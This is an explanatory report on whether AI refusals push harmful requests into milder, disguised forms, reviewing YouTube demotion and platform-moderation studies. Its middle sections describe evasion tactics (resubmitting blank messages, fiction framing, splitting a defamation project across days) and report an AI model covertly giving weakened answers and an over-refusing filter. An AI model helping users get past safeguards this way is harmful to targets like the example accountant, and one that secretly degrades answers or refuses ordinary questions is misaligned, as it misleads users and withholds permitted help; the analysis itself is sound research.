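# Do AI refusals push harmful requests into milder, harder-to-flag forms?

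## What would it mean for harmful requests to become milder?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, mostly for help with violence, fraud, abuse and similar harms. Some people then give up. Others may try again with a request that sounds more innocent and that a safety system is less likely to flag. If enough people do this, refusals are partly changing the form of harmful requests instead of stopping them.

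No known study measures a shift toward milder requests to AI assistants, but social media offers a precedent. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, found that sharing of conspiracy videos then fell on Twitter and Reddit, while sharing of other, "less overtly harmful" videos from conspiracy channels rose on Reddit. How well the analogy applies to AI assistants depends a good deal on who notices when a platform or an assistant steps in.

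### Who notices the intervention

YouTube's approach is usually called demotion, which means leaving content available but recommending or showing it less. YouTube demoted borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without clearly breaking them, and harmful misinformation, such as videos promoting fake miracle cures. The company estimated that the change affected less than one percent of the content on the site. Subscribers and people who searched could still come across the videos.

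*Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how platforms demote videos without deleting them. YouTube's software first gathers a few hundred candidate videos for a viewer and then ranks them. A platform can demote a video by keeping it out of the candidate pool or by lowering its rank, either for everyone or only for some viewers. A classifier, a program trained on examples that human raters have labeled, picks which videos to demote. Hardly anyone outside the company can tell when this happens, because a demoted video, unlike a deleted one, stays up and only draws fewer viewers, which can happen for many other reasons.

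Platforms have a motive for keeping demotions secret. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) explains that people who learn of a sanction can open new accounts, or work out by trial and error what the classifier lets through. With limited exceptions, the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to tell users whose posts they demote.

An AI refusal is much harder to miss, at least for the user who receives it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, describe traditional refusal training as teaching a model to make a binary decision about the prompt: comply fully or refuse outright. The user sees the result immediately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies. Of the refusals, 90% were explicit, 55% offered help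 with something else, and 39% supplied a safer alternative. So the user can often learn from a single message that the request failed and roughly what sort of request would succeed. Li and colleagues suspect that the reason a model gives for refusing affects whether people change course or merely rephrase, but they had no data on what users did next.

OpenAI has partly moved away from outright refusals. GPT-5's safe-completion training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. A borderline request may then get a general overview without the operational detail, so the model supplies the milder version before the user has reworded anything.

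An output filter is a separate program that checks what a model writes and blocks or replaces it. The filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a small language model. It takes a short policy statement, the user's prompt and the reply, and produces a new verdict after every token (a word or piece of a word), so an operator can cut off an answer partway through. The company decides what the user sees when that happens. In tests by Li and colleagues, filters blocked about 2% of requests, and the only response was an error.

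Anthropic discloses more about Claude Fable 5, which has automated checks on users' requests and everything else the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request trips a check, the user sees a notice and a less capable model usually answers under its own label. Users who turn off the automatic switch can edit their message and try again. Anthropic also tells users who return to Fable 5 after a switch that editing the earlier message "often helps." This is sensible advice for users stopped by mistake, but it is also available to users whose requests were correctly flagged.

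Anthropic briefly tried something closer to demotion. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company made this safeguard visible after an outcry from researchers and developers. Anthropic had expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. When a limit is hidden, the user sees no refusal and so has little reason to reword the request.

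The YouTube episode and an ordinary AI refusal differ at the step where adaptation would begin. Buntain and colleagues point out that creators could not know that YouTube had flagged their videos, and viewers had not asked for anything. A person whom an assistant refuses knows within seconds and can try a new wording right away. This difference should make adaptation easier with AI, but it also means that the rise on Reddit may have come about in a quite different way.

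### Blunt wording and serious harm

A harmful request can become milder in overtness, which is how plainly its wording shows a harmful aim, or in severity, which is how much harm would follow if the assistant complied. The two often go together, so it is easy to mistake a drop in one for a drop in the other.

Suppose Tom has a grudge against a former colleague, an accountant named Dana, and wants to ruin her reputation. He could make any of the four requests below.

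| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Blunt wording** | "Give me a nasty nickname for Dana to mutter under my breath." | "Write fake posts saying Dana steals from clients. I want her to lose her job." |
| **Mild wording** | "Help me write a fair review of what it was like to work with Dana." | "Write a post by a client who noticed money missing after an accountant handled the file." |

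The last of these does serious harm only because Tom knows the story is false and plans to add Dana's name. Neither fact appears in the text, so a novelist could send the same sentence. Requests like this make up the gray zone, where the purpose could be innocent or harmful depending on context.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of two requests that differ in overtness but not in severity. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the slightly blunter one. One pair of prompts can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a user could get the same information just by making a request less overt.

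The distinction also affects what researchers can count. For their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had a model sort roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users into benign, dual-use and malicious, based on the prompt alone. These labels depend heavily on how overt the prompt is. If a thousand people like Tom reworded their requests, some prompts would move from malicious to dual-use, but Dana and others in her position would be no safer. The phrase "less overtly harmful" in the YouTube study has a similar limitation, since Buntain and colleagues grouped those videos by channel and did not score how much damage each one could do.

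### Six things Tom can do next

Suppose Tom sends the blunt request for fake posts about theft, and the assistant refuses.

A user who is refused can repeat the request. This can work because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found users who relied on this. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, and a blank message made the model try again. In every other set of logs, the share was 5.5% or less.

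Tom can soften the request, which means asking for something less harmful. He drops the theft story and asks for a harsh but truthful review to post under his own name. The request is now both less overt and less severe. He may dislike Dana as much as ever, but the review would hurt her less than the theft story.

With disguise, Tom keeps the same harmful aim and changes only how overt it is, wording the request so that it looks harmless. He says he is writing a novel about a crooked accountant and needs six posts by angry clients, each in a different voice. He plans to add Dana's name afterwards.

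Splitting means asking separately for parts of a harmful project that each look ordinary alone. On Monday, Tom asks which review sites people check before hiring an accountant. On Tuesday, he asks how to make his writing sound like several different people. On Wednesday, he asks for a paragraph in the voice of a customer who feels cheated. A reviewer who read only one of these conversations would find nothing to object to, but Tom uses the answers together to write fake reviews attacking an accountant.

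Tom exits if he takes the request elsewhere, such as to a chatbot with looser rules or a cheap freelancer, or writes the material himself. He may instead give up, which is the intended result of a refusal. The company that runs the assistant has trouble telling exit from giving up, because the conversation stops in both cases.

People also combine these moves. In May 2020 YouTube deleted *Plandemic*, a video of debunked claims about vaccines and the pandemic. Buntain and colleagues tracked what Twitter users linked to afterwards. They found links to new uploads of the same video on YouTube (repeating) and to BitChute, a video site with lighter moderation (exit).

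### What a "yes" would require

Refusals push harmful requests into milder forms only if being refused causes the same people, with the same aims, to ask in milder forms. Disguising a request or splitting it up fits that description. Softening it fits if Tom still wants to hurt Dana but settles for less. Repeating a request doesn't change its wording, and a person who exits or gives up doesn't send the assistant a milder request.

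The average request can still become milder if the bluntest users leave and everyone else asks exactly as before. To rule out this composition effect, researchers have to follow individuals over time, which the available data do not always allow. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two large public collections of chatbot conversations that Kireyev used, contains no user identifiers, so researchers cannot tell from it whether someone who left after a refusal came back in a new conversation with a milder version of the request.

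Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, can also look like a harmful request becoming milder, because the innocent user has every reason to rephrase. In June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter on Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since revised its biology filter, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* confirms that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model after the revision. If a toxicologist keeps editing a question until Fable 5 answers it, the record looks the same as Tom's with his novel, with a flagged request followed by a similar one in milder words that gets through.

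Even a researcher who could follow individuals and knew their aims would have to show that the refusal caused the change, because people who are refused differ from people who get answers. In Kireyev's data, users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after other replies. Kireyev then adjusted for the content of the prompts, which was possible because a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts. The gap shrank to 3 points, small enough to be chance. Most of the raw difference came from the prompts, since people who send risky ones tend to leave early whatever reply they get. This evidence is indirect, because Kireyev measured whether users sent another message, not how overt their next request was. But a plain comparison of how refused and unrefused users word their next messages could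 also mistake differences between the users for an effect of refusal.

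## What happened when YouTube stopped recommending conspiracy videos?

YouTube did not choose at random which videos to demote, so Buntain and colleagues, too, would have learned little from simply comparing demoted videos with the rest. They instead used counts of how often people posted links to different kinds of YouTube videos before and after January 25, 2019, when the company announced the change. Their result applies to AI refusals only by analogy.

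The announcement date is an imperfect cutoff for before-and-after comparisons. YouTube described a gradual change that would at first affect "a very small set of videos in the United States." By December the company had made more than 30 separate changes to reduce such recommendations, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. The announcement also came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on how the site steered viewers toward conspiracy videos, according to Kelleher's *Up Next* (2019).

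### Counting links before and after

The researchers searched 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from October 2018 to May 2019 for links to four sets of YouTube videos. One set held videos labeled as conspiracy content, which YouTube was demonstrably recommending less. A much larger set held videos from conspiracy-oriented channels, whatever each video was about. A third came from the "alternative influence network," a loose group of political commentators who oppose progressive politics, some of them on the far right. The fourth, used for comparison, came from mainstream news channels.

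| Videos | Number | Links on Twitter | Links on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled conspiracy videos | 6,752 | Fell about 0.7% a day | Fell about 0.7% a day |
| Videos from 80 conspiracy channels | About 85,800 | No significant change | Level rose about 16% |
| Alternative influence videos | 40,764 | Downward trend | Downward trend |
| Mainstream news videos | 790,000 | Upward trend | Upward trend; level rose about 10% |

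The method behind these results is called interrupted time series. A researcher fits a line to the data before an event and another to the data after it, then asks whether the line jumped or changed slope. The textbook equation is:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Dₜ(t − T) + eₜ

Here yₜ is the amount of sharing on day t, and T is the day of the announcement. Dₜ is 0 before the announcement and 1 afterward. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the announcement, and eₜ is the part of yₜ that the model doesn't explain. β₂ measures the change in level after the announcement, and β₃ measures the change in trend.

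Suppose Reddit users post 1,000 links a day to a set of videos. If the count rises to 1,160 right after the announcement and stays there, the level has changed. If it instead falls by 0.7% every day, the trend has changed, and after a month users post about 810 links a day. The labeled conspiracy videos followed the second pattern on both platforms. At that rate, sharing would fall by nearly 60% by the end of May, which is a large drop given that the measure didn't delete any videos.

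A gradual rollout should change the trend, since more videos lose recommendations each week. The results for labeled videos fit this pattern well, but those for conspiracy channels on Reddit show a jump in level at the announcement, when by YouTube's own account very little had changed yet.

The equation that Buntain and colleagues used also has no constant and no term for the trend before the announcement. Without a trend term, the model treats the earlier months as flat, so steady growth can appear as a jump. If links to some set of videos grew by 0.2% a day through all eight months, and YouTube's announcement had no effect on them, the model would still find a jump of about 12% and an upward trend afterward. The jump would come from comparing the level in late January with the average of the previous 116 days, which is roughly the level 58 days earlier. The results for mainstream news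 on Reddit show both a jump and an upward trend. Steady growth explains the results for the conspiracy channels less fully, since the reported change is in level alone, but growth that began before January and then leveled off could produce that change.

The estimate can also include the effects of other events in late January. On the day of YouTube's announcement, FBI agents arrested Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, and the longest US government shutdown up to that point ended. News channels and conspiracy channels both make videos about events like these.

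### Creators who adapt and slots that refill

Buntain and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise on Reddit. The first is that some creators may have adapted by removing their most blatant videos and posting tamer ones that the classifier would let through. YouTube did not tell creators which videos it had demoted, but they could see their own view counts, and YouTube had publicly named miracle cures, the flat earth and 9/11 as examples of what it would demote.

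The other explanation is that YouTube's recommender fills the freed slots with other videos, since it still has to suggest something when a video ends. If it drops a flat-earth video, the next candidate for the same viewer may be a related video that the classifier doesn't flag, perhaps from the same channel. More people then see that video, and some of them post it on Reddit. Milder videos would then spread further even if creators and viewers didn't change their behavior.

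These two have quite different parallels in AI refusals. A creator who tones down a video resembles a user who rewords a refused request. Slot refill is closest to an assistant that answers a harmful request with a safer substitute. There, the system makes the change, and the user's aims and wording may stay the same.

The evidence that creators adapted is thin. Buntain and colleagues pointed to 372 videos that had been deleted or made private, as one would expect if creators were cleaning up their channels. But the researchers had selected about 90 conspiracy channels, and only 80 were still available to study. Some of the 372 videos may have disappeared because a whole channel closed or YouTube terminated it. The count doesn't distinguish those from videos that creators removed individually, or show whether anyone made milder videos to replace them.

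There is better evidence about what YouTube recommended in place of conspiracy videos, because other researchers tracked the recommendations themselves. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the 20 videos YouTube suggested next. The software wasn't logged in, so the results leave out personalized recommendations.

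A classifier then estimated how likely each of the most recommended videos was to be conspiratorial. At the cutoff the researchers used, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of all the conspiratorial ones. Viewers' comments accounted for nearly two-thirds of its estimate, and the transcript, title, description and tags made up the rest, so a creator would have had trouble evading it by cleaning up only the title.

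At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, published that month, reported that US watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had dropped by more than 50%. In December the company raised its figure to 70%, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Faddoul and colleagues considered these figures mostly consistent with their own. But when they gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, the decline partly reversed after May, and by early 2020 conspiratorial recommendations were only 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

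Slot refill doesn't fit the timing of the Reddit result well. The steady decline in recommendations started more than two months after January 25, about halfway through the period in which Buntain and colleagues looked for an effect. Few slots had opened up when the sharing of conspiracy-channel videos reportedly jumped. Personalized recommendations may have changed sooner, but neither group could observe them.

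The end of 2018 also looks like a poor baseline. Faddoul and colleagues described it as a conspiracy boom on YouTube. If people were also sharing more conspiracy videos than usual then, some of the later fall in links to labeled videos may have been a return to normal.

Faddoul and colleagues did find that slots refilled, though mostly not with milder videos from the same channels. YouTube seemed to choose what to demote largely by channel. The ten channels with the most conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019, including British conspiracy theorist David Icke's, fell from more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations to less than 0.5%. Five other channels, Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of them mixed conspiracy material with legitimate videos.

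If YouTube demoted a whole channel, its milder videos would have lost recommendations along with its worst ones, so they could have done little to fill the gap. This may not apply to all 80 channels in the Reddit analysis, since Faddoul and colleagues also found conspiracy channels that YouTube kept recommending throughout. The rise of Fox News and Science Channel also calls for some caution, because the classifier sometimes mistook debunking for conspiracy and could easily have mislabeled a science broadcaster's program about UFOs.

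Faddoul and colleagues suggested three possible explanations for the partial rebound after May. Creators may have worked out how the moderation operated and started getting around it, YouTube may have been replacing manual review with automation, or it may have loosened its criteria because viewers were unhappy or watching less. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Mainstream news rose too

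The increase in conspiracy-channel links on Reddit is probably not due to chance. The estimate is 0.163, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) of 0.049. Chance would rarely produce an estimate more than three standard errors from zero, even allowing for the several sets and platforms the researchers tested. Whether the increase had anything to do with conspiracy videos is much less certain.

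The level of links to mainstream news on Reddit also rose, by 0.097 with a standard error of 0.043. YouTube's action against flat-earth videos presumably did not make news channels milder. If Reddit users were posting more YouTube links of many kinds, only the 0.066 gap between the conspiracy-channel and news estimates needs a separate explanation. Buntain and colleagues did not test this gap. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives it a standard error of 0.065, about the size of the gap itself, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two increases.

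The two estimates probably aren't independent, because a busy week on Reddit increases links of every kind. That would make the gap between them stronger evidence than the rough calculation suggests, but their errors would need a correlation of about 0.74 for the gap to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the raw figures, too, mainstream news gained more than conspiracy channels did on both Twitter and Reddit.

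Mainstream news is arguably a poor comparison, since YouTube was promoting it. The company had prioritized outlets such as CNN and Fox News in search results and "watch next" panels since 2017, and it reported that viewing of its authoritative news partners grew by 60% in 2019. Fox News is in Buntain and colleagues' comparison group and is also one of the five channels whose conspiratorial recommendations grew. If the crackdown on conspiracy videos sent viewers to news channels, subtracting the rise in news links removes part of the crackdown's effect.

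This objection has some force, but the dates weaken it. In its June 2019 post, YouTube said it was about to start showing viewers of borderline videos more news from top channels, so that change would have come after the sharing data end. Its earlier promotion of news had been running for more than a year by January and does not obviously explain a jump that month. A randomized trial of demotion would not need such a benchmark.

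The Twitter results are also hard to explain. There was no significant change there for the same channels over the same months, despite the same announcement. Reddit may be different because its users gather in forums on particular subjects, and a conspiracy forum can keep a channel's new videos circulating among people who want them. But creator adaptation and slot refill both happen on YouTube, so either would probably have some effect on both platforms.

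### Whether the videos were milder

Nobody rated the channel videos individually, so whether a video counted as "less overtly harmful" depended only on which set it belonged to. A channel's video about gardening would count the same as its video accusing a named family of faking a school shooting, as long as neither was on the list of labeled videos.

The sets also overlap, with 2,615 of the 6,752 labeled conspiracy videos appearing in the channel set. They make up only about 3% of the channel set's videos but may account for a larger share of its links. Links to labeled videos were falling overall, so including these videos probably lowered the channel total, and links to the other videos may have risen by more than 16%. The overlap therefore doesn't create the finding, but it makes the channel set an imprecise proxy for milder content.

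*YouNICon* (2023), a later dataset of 596,967 videos from 1,912 channels known to have produced conspiracy content, includes the kind of check that was missing. People labeled 3,161 of the videos by hand as being about a conspiracy or not. Applying labels like these to the videos that Reddit users posted before and after January 2019 could show whether the mix had become less conspiratorial, though it wouldn't measure severity.

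The subjects YouTube mostly stopped recommending were not necessarily the most dangerous. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had publicly named. Videos about QAnon and a "deep state" remained among the most common conspiratorial recommendations. QAnon is the belief, based on anonymous posts by someone claiming access to government secrets, that a hidden cabal runs the country. In 2019 the FBI had warned that conspiracy theories of this kind were very likely to motivate some extremists to commit crimes, sometimes violent ones. People who shifted from flat-earth videos to QAnon videos would be moving from a subject YouTube was visibly policing to a more dangerous one.

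Studying only the 80 surviving channels may also have inflated the increase. If a channel disappears, its audience may move to similar channels that remain. Links to the survivors would then rise even if links to conspiracy channels overall stayed level or fell. In the terms used for AI assistants, that would be closer to exit than to softening.

Link counts also don't measure how many people watched a video. A few busy accounts can post hundreds of links that hardly anyone opens, and people share conspiracy videos to mock them as well as to recommend them. Buntain and colleagues counted links per day and did not track individual users, so the Reddit users who posted more channel videos may never have posted the labeled ones.

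### The abstract's changing emphasis

Buntain and colleagues worded their main finding more strongly in the April 2021 journal article than in the last preprint, from January 2021. In the preprint's abstract, they reported "no significant effect in Twitter" for the conspiracy channels and an increase in level on Reddit, which they said raised concerns about how content producers were responding.

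In the published abstract, Buntain and colleagues did not mention that the effect appeared on Reddit but not on Twitter. They hedged, writing that YouTube's actions "may have unintended consequences in pushing less overtly harmful conspiratorial content," and extended the concern to consumers. In both abstracts, they mentioned the upward trend in mainstream news on Reddit but not that its level had also risen.

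The one-line summary on the study's web page at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics goes a little further, stating that sharing of "other conspiracy-oriented content increased" without naming the platform. The cautious preprint abstract appears below it, and the results section by Buntain and colleagues on the same page specifies Reddit. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the study found a general shift.

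### Who watches, and how they get there

Later research on YouTube's audiences gives some reason to doubt that demotion affected committed viewers of conspiracy content. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020. They used lists of channels that journalists and academics had classed as extremist or as "alternative," a milder category that includes men's rights activists and critics of social justice movements. About 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% anything from an extremist one. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

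People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of the views of alternative videos and 85% of the views of extremist ones. Many viewers arrived through links on other sites. Among participants who did not subscribe to such channels, only 3% watched a video from one because YouTube had recommended it.

YouTube's 2019 change left search results and recommendations to subscribers mostly unchanged. So it may have kept casual viewers from coming across conspiracy videos while barely affecting the small, devoted audience, who most resemble an AI user with a settled harmful aim. The loss of casual viewers could explain why links to the labeled videos fell, even if no one switched to milder ones, because people can't share a video they never see.

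These viewing habits date from after the change and may have been quite different before it, according to the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*. Chen and colleagues raised the possibility that YouTube had already radicalized its susceptible viewers by 2019.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) tracked the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 through December 2019. The audience for far-right videos was small and roughly stable over those four years, and recommendations could plausibly account for only a fraction of its viewing. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, which attack progressive movements but mostly don't endorse far-right ideas, grew steadily in both numbers and watch time.

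This growth had started years before YouTube demoted anything, although the months around January 2019 alone could suggest a move from extreme content to similar but milder content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no clear evidence that the milder channels were a gateway to the far right. They concluded that political viewing on YouTube mostly reflected preferences that people also showed elsewhere on the web. Their results also show that views can grow while links decline, since the anti-woke channels overlap with the alternative influence network, whose links were becoming rarer on Twitter and Reddit in early 2019.

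Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who worked with Chen, later studied YouTube videos embedded in other websites. The study followed more than 1,000 US desktop users for six months and found that they saw more YouTube videos on other sites than on YouTube itself, according to Northeastern University's *Extremist communities continue to rely on YouTube for hosting*. Those who saw videos from alternative or extremist channels on other sites were more likely to later watch such channels on YouTube. Demoting videos in YouTube's recommendations therefore doesn't stop a Reddit link from bringing in viewers whom those recommendations no longer reach.

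## Do people switch to borderline content when platforms demote or delete?

A platform can avoid most of the problems with the YouTube evidence by demoting content for randomly chosen users. Nextdoor, a social network where neighbors talk under their real names, has done this twice. Neither trial changed what members posted, but the trials were not well suited to detecting a shift to milder content. Evidence from social media also applies to AI refusals only by analogy.

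### Two trials on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzed 100,000 members in each trial. Half saw Nextdoor as usual, and the other half saw it with offensive content hidden.

The first trial began in August 2022 and covered comments. Nextdoor hid a comment only after another member reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had read it, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as they appeared. Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

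Members did not visit, read or post significantly more or less in either trial, and they wrote about as much offensive content as before. The only other significant change was a slight drop in the average toxicity of the comments they saw, as expected from a filter on toxic comments.

The second trial could easily have missed a shift to borderline content. Nextdoor hid posts that scored 0.70 or higher, but the researchers counted a member's own posts as offensive if they scored 0.60 or higher. A member whose posts went from 0.75 to 0.65 would have escaped the filter without changing the count. A separate count of posts between 0.60 and 0.70 would have shown such a shift.

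Offensive posting was also very rare. In the second trial, members averaged about 0.002 offensive comments each. Grüning and Katsaros could reliably detect changes of 0.02 standard deviations or more, which for this outcome is roughly half the average. A Bayesian test on a sample of 1,000 members favored no effect on offensive posting. This adds little evidence, because the same test also favored no effect on views of offensive comments, which had fallen by about 70%.

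The most serious limitation is that Nextdoor randomized who saw offensive content, not whose content it hid. If Tom had posted an insult about Dana, members with the filter would have missed it and members without it would have seen it, whichever group Tom was in. The trials therefore test whether people write fewer insults when they read fewer. They barely test whether authors adapt when their posts lose readers. Authors also had little reason to adapt, because Nextdoor didn't tell them it was hiding anything.

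### Hidden comments and deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) comes closer to the question because it followed people whose comments Facebook hid or deleted. It examined 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the author.

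A comment just above a threshold is nearly the same as one just below it, and authors can't see the scores. Which side a comment lands on is therefore close to luck, and the researchers could compare what the two groups of authors did next. The thresholds weren't absolute, since moderators sometimes removed comments below the line and other systems spared some above it. To allow for this, the researchers used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design:

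effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

Suppose authors just above the line have 0.05 fewer violations in the following week than authors just below it, and their comments are 40 percentage points more likely to be deleted. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.125 fewer violations (0.05 ÷ 0.4). The actual estimates for people with no recent violations were as follows.

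| Change per user | After deletion and a warning | After hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, 7 days | −0.117 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, 28 days | −0.192 | +0.032 (not significant) |
| All posts and comments, 7 days | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| All posts and comments, 28 days | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |

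Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so deletion cut violations by about half. Some of that drop came from people commenting less. The same users wrote about 13 posts and comments that week, and deletion reduced this by 4.6. By a rough calculation, violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. But over 28 days, the drop in violations was still significant and the drop in commenting was not.

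Fewer later violations don't rule out a switch to milder substitutes, because the researchers counted only the comments that Facebook caught. Suppose Facebook deletes a user's comment threatening to break someone's legs, and he next writes that he hopes the person has good health insurance. If the classifier misses the new comment, the user appears to have started following the rules. Fewer violations could mean that people stopped making threats, made less serious ones or disguised them.

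Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether comments clustered just below the thresholds, as they would if people reworded them until they barely passed, and found no sign of it. This is weak evidence against rewording in general, because people who can't see the score can't aim just below a threshold, and an effective rewording may score far below it.

Grüning and Katsaros attribute the difference between hiding and deletion to the warning Facebook sent people when it deleted their comments. People whose comments it hid had no idea anything had happened. That explanation is plausible, but deletion also removed the comment altogether, and people with an earlier violation lost the right to post for a day. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants, even though Facebook gave them no sign that a comment had disappeared, so part of the benefit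 in those threads must have come from removing a provocation.

An earlier randomized trial on Twitter, which Katsaros also worked on, better isolated the effect of notice. Twitter asked some people who were about to send an offensive reply to reconsider it. They sent fewer offensive replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets, though a small minority edited their tweets to make them more toxic, according to *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024). Being asked to reconsider is more like an AI refusal than a deletion is, because the author can change the wording before anyone else reads it.

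### Who left Reddit and who stayed

Harsher measures also drive some people away, which can make a platform look milder even if the people who stay don't change what they post. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for promoting hate, including the large political forums r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse. Members kept their accounts and could post elsewhere on the site.

*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed 16,540 regular members of 15 of these forums for seven months before and after the ban. It looked only at their posts elsewhere on Reddit, and used a comparison group of users from three large forums that stayed open. Of the affected users, 15.6% stopped posting on Reddit entirely, compared with about 2% of the comparison group.

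Before the ban, the people who later left had an average toxicity score of 0.167, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed. Their departure alone would have lowered the group's average from about 0.150 to 0.147. The remaining users then became slightly less toxic, reaching 0.141. About a third of the overall drop therefore came from people leaving.

Users who stayed typically shifted to slightly milder language, with toxicity falling by 4.1% relative to the comparison group. But about 5% of users became much more hostile. Their toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the average score before the ban.

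Toxicity scores mostly reflect how rude a comment is, so they measure overtness rather than severity. This distinction matters for r/The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined by removing it from search results and making visitors click through a warning, then restricted further, and eventually banned. Cima and colleagues describe work by Amaury Trujillo and Stefano Cresci, who found that activity and toxicity fell after the quarantine and restrictions, but members' politics became more polarized and the news they shared became less factual. Polite misinformation could do more damage than rude misinformation if more people believe it. Other researchers found no notable change in racist and misogynistic comments after the quarantine, so there is some doubt about whether the language became milder at all.

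Cima and colleagues think many of the users who left Reddit moved to other platforms, but their data cover only Reddit, so they could not confirm this. In earlier research on banned Reddit communities, people who moved to new sites posted much less there, though some became more toxic and more radical.

A ban can also lead people to a better forum. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) examines a Reddit forum that helps men leave misogynistic online movements. After Reddit banned two of these movements' forums, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, activity in the recovery forum rose by 88.4% and 64.5% respectively. But the recovery forum had only 12,720 users in the data, against more than 170,000 in the two banned forums, so most members of the banned forums evidently didn't join it.

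Quarantines had little effect on the recovery forum, even though members had to click through a warning to get in. After that, they could carry on as before. This counts against the idea that people's responses to moderation depend only on whether they notice it.

### What counts as compliance after a removal

The largest study of how individuals respond to moderation has the same limitation as the Facebook study. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million notices from January 2021 to December 2025 in which Reddit moderators or their bots told users why they had removed a post. The researchers then scored each user from 0 to 1 on three responses: withdrawal (posting much less), resistance (having an unusually large share of later posts moderated) and compliance (doing neither).

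Compliance averaged 0.878 after removals for formatting mistakes but 0.765 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Withdrawal was higher after removals for harmful or illegal content, at 0.145 compared with 0.081. People who break serious rules therefore seem more likely to leave or reoffend than people who make formatting mistakes, though most of them do neither.

But a user who learned to phrase the same harmful post more carefully would also count as compliant. Zhou and colleagues note a similar problem in earlier research, where it was unclear whether people who kept posting after an explanation were following the rules or getting around them, but their own measure doesn't resolve it. Only about 1% of the notices concerned harmful or illegal content. The study is also observational, so users who post such content may differ in many ways from those who make formatting mistakes.

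Zhou and colleagues found that users complied more and withdrew less when a bot removed their post than when a human moderator did, and the gap was wider for harmful content. They suggest that people take an automated removal less personally. If that holds for chatbots, refused users would tend to stay and adjust their requests. However, the study's compliance score does not distinguish users who change their aim from those who change only their wording.

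### Coded tags on Instagram

Researchers can see disguise more directly when a platform bans particular words, because they can look for altered versions of them. Instagram banned tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that users adopted misspelled variants, which let them keep finding one another's posts.

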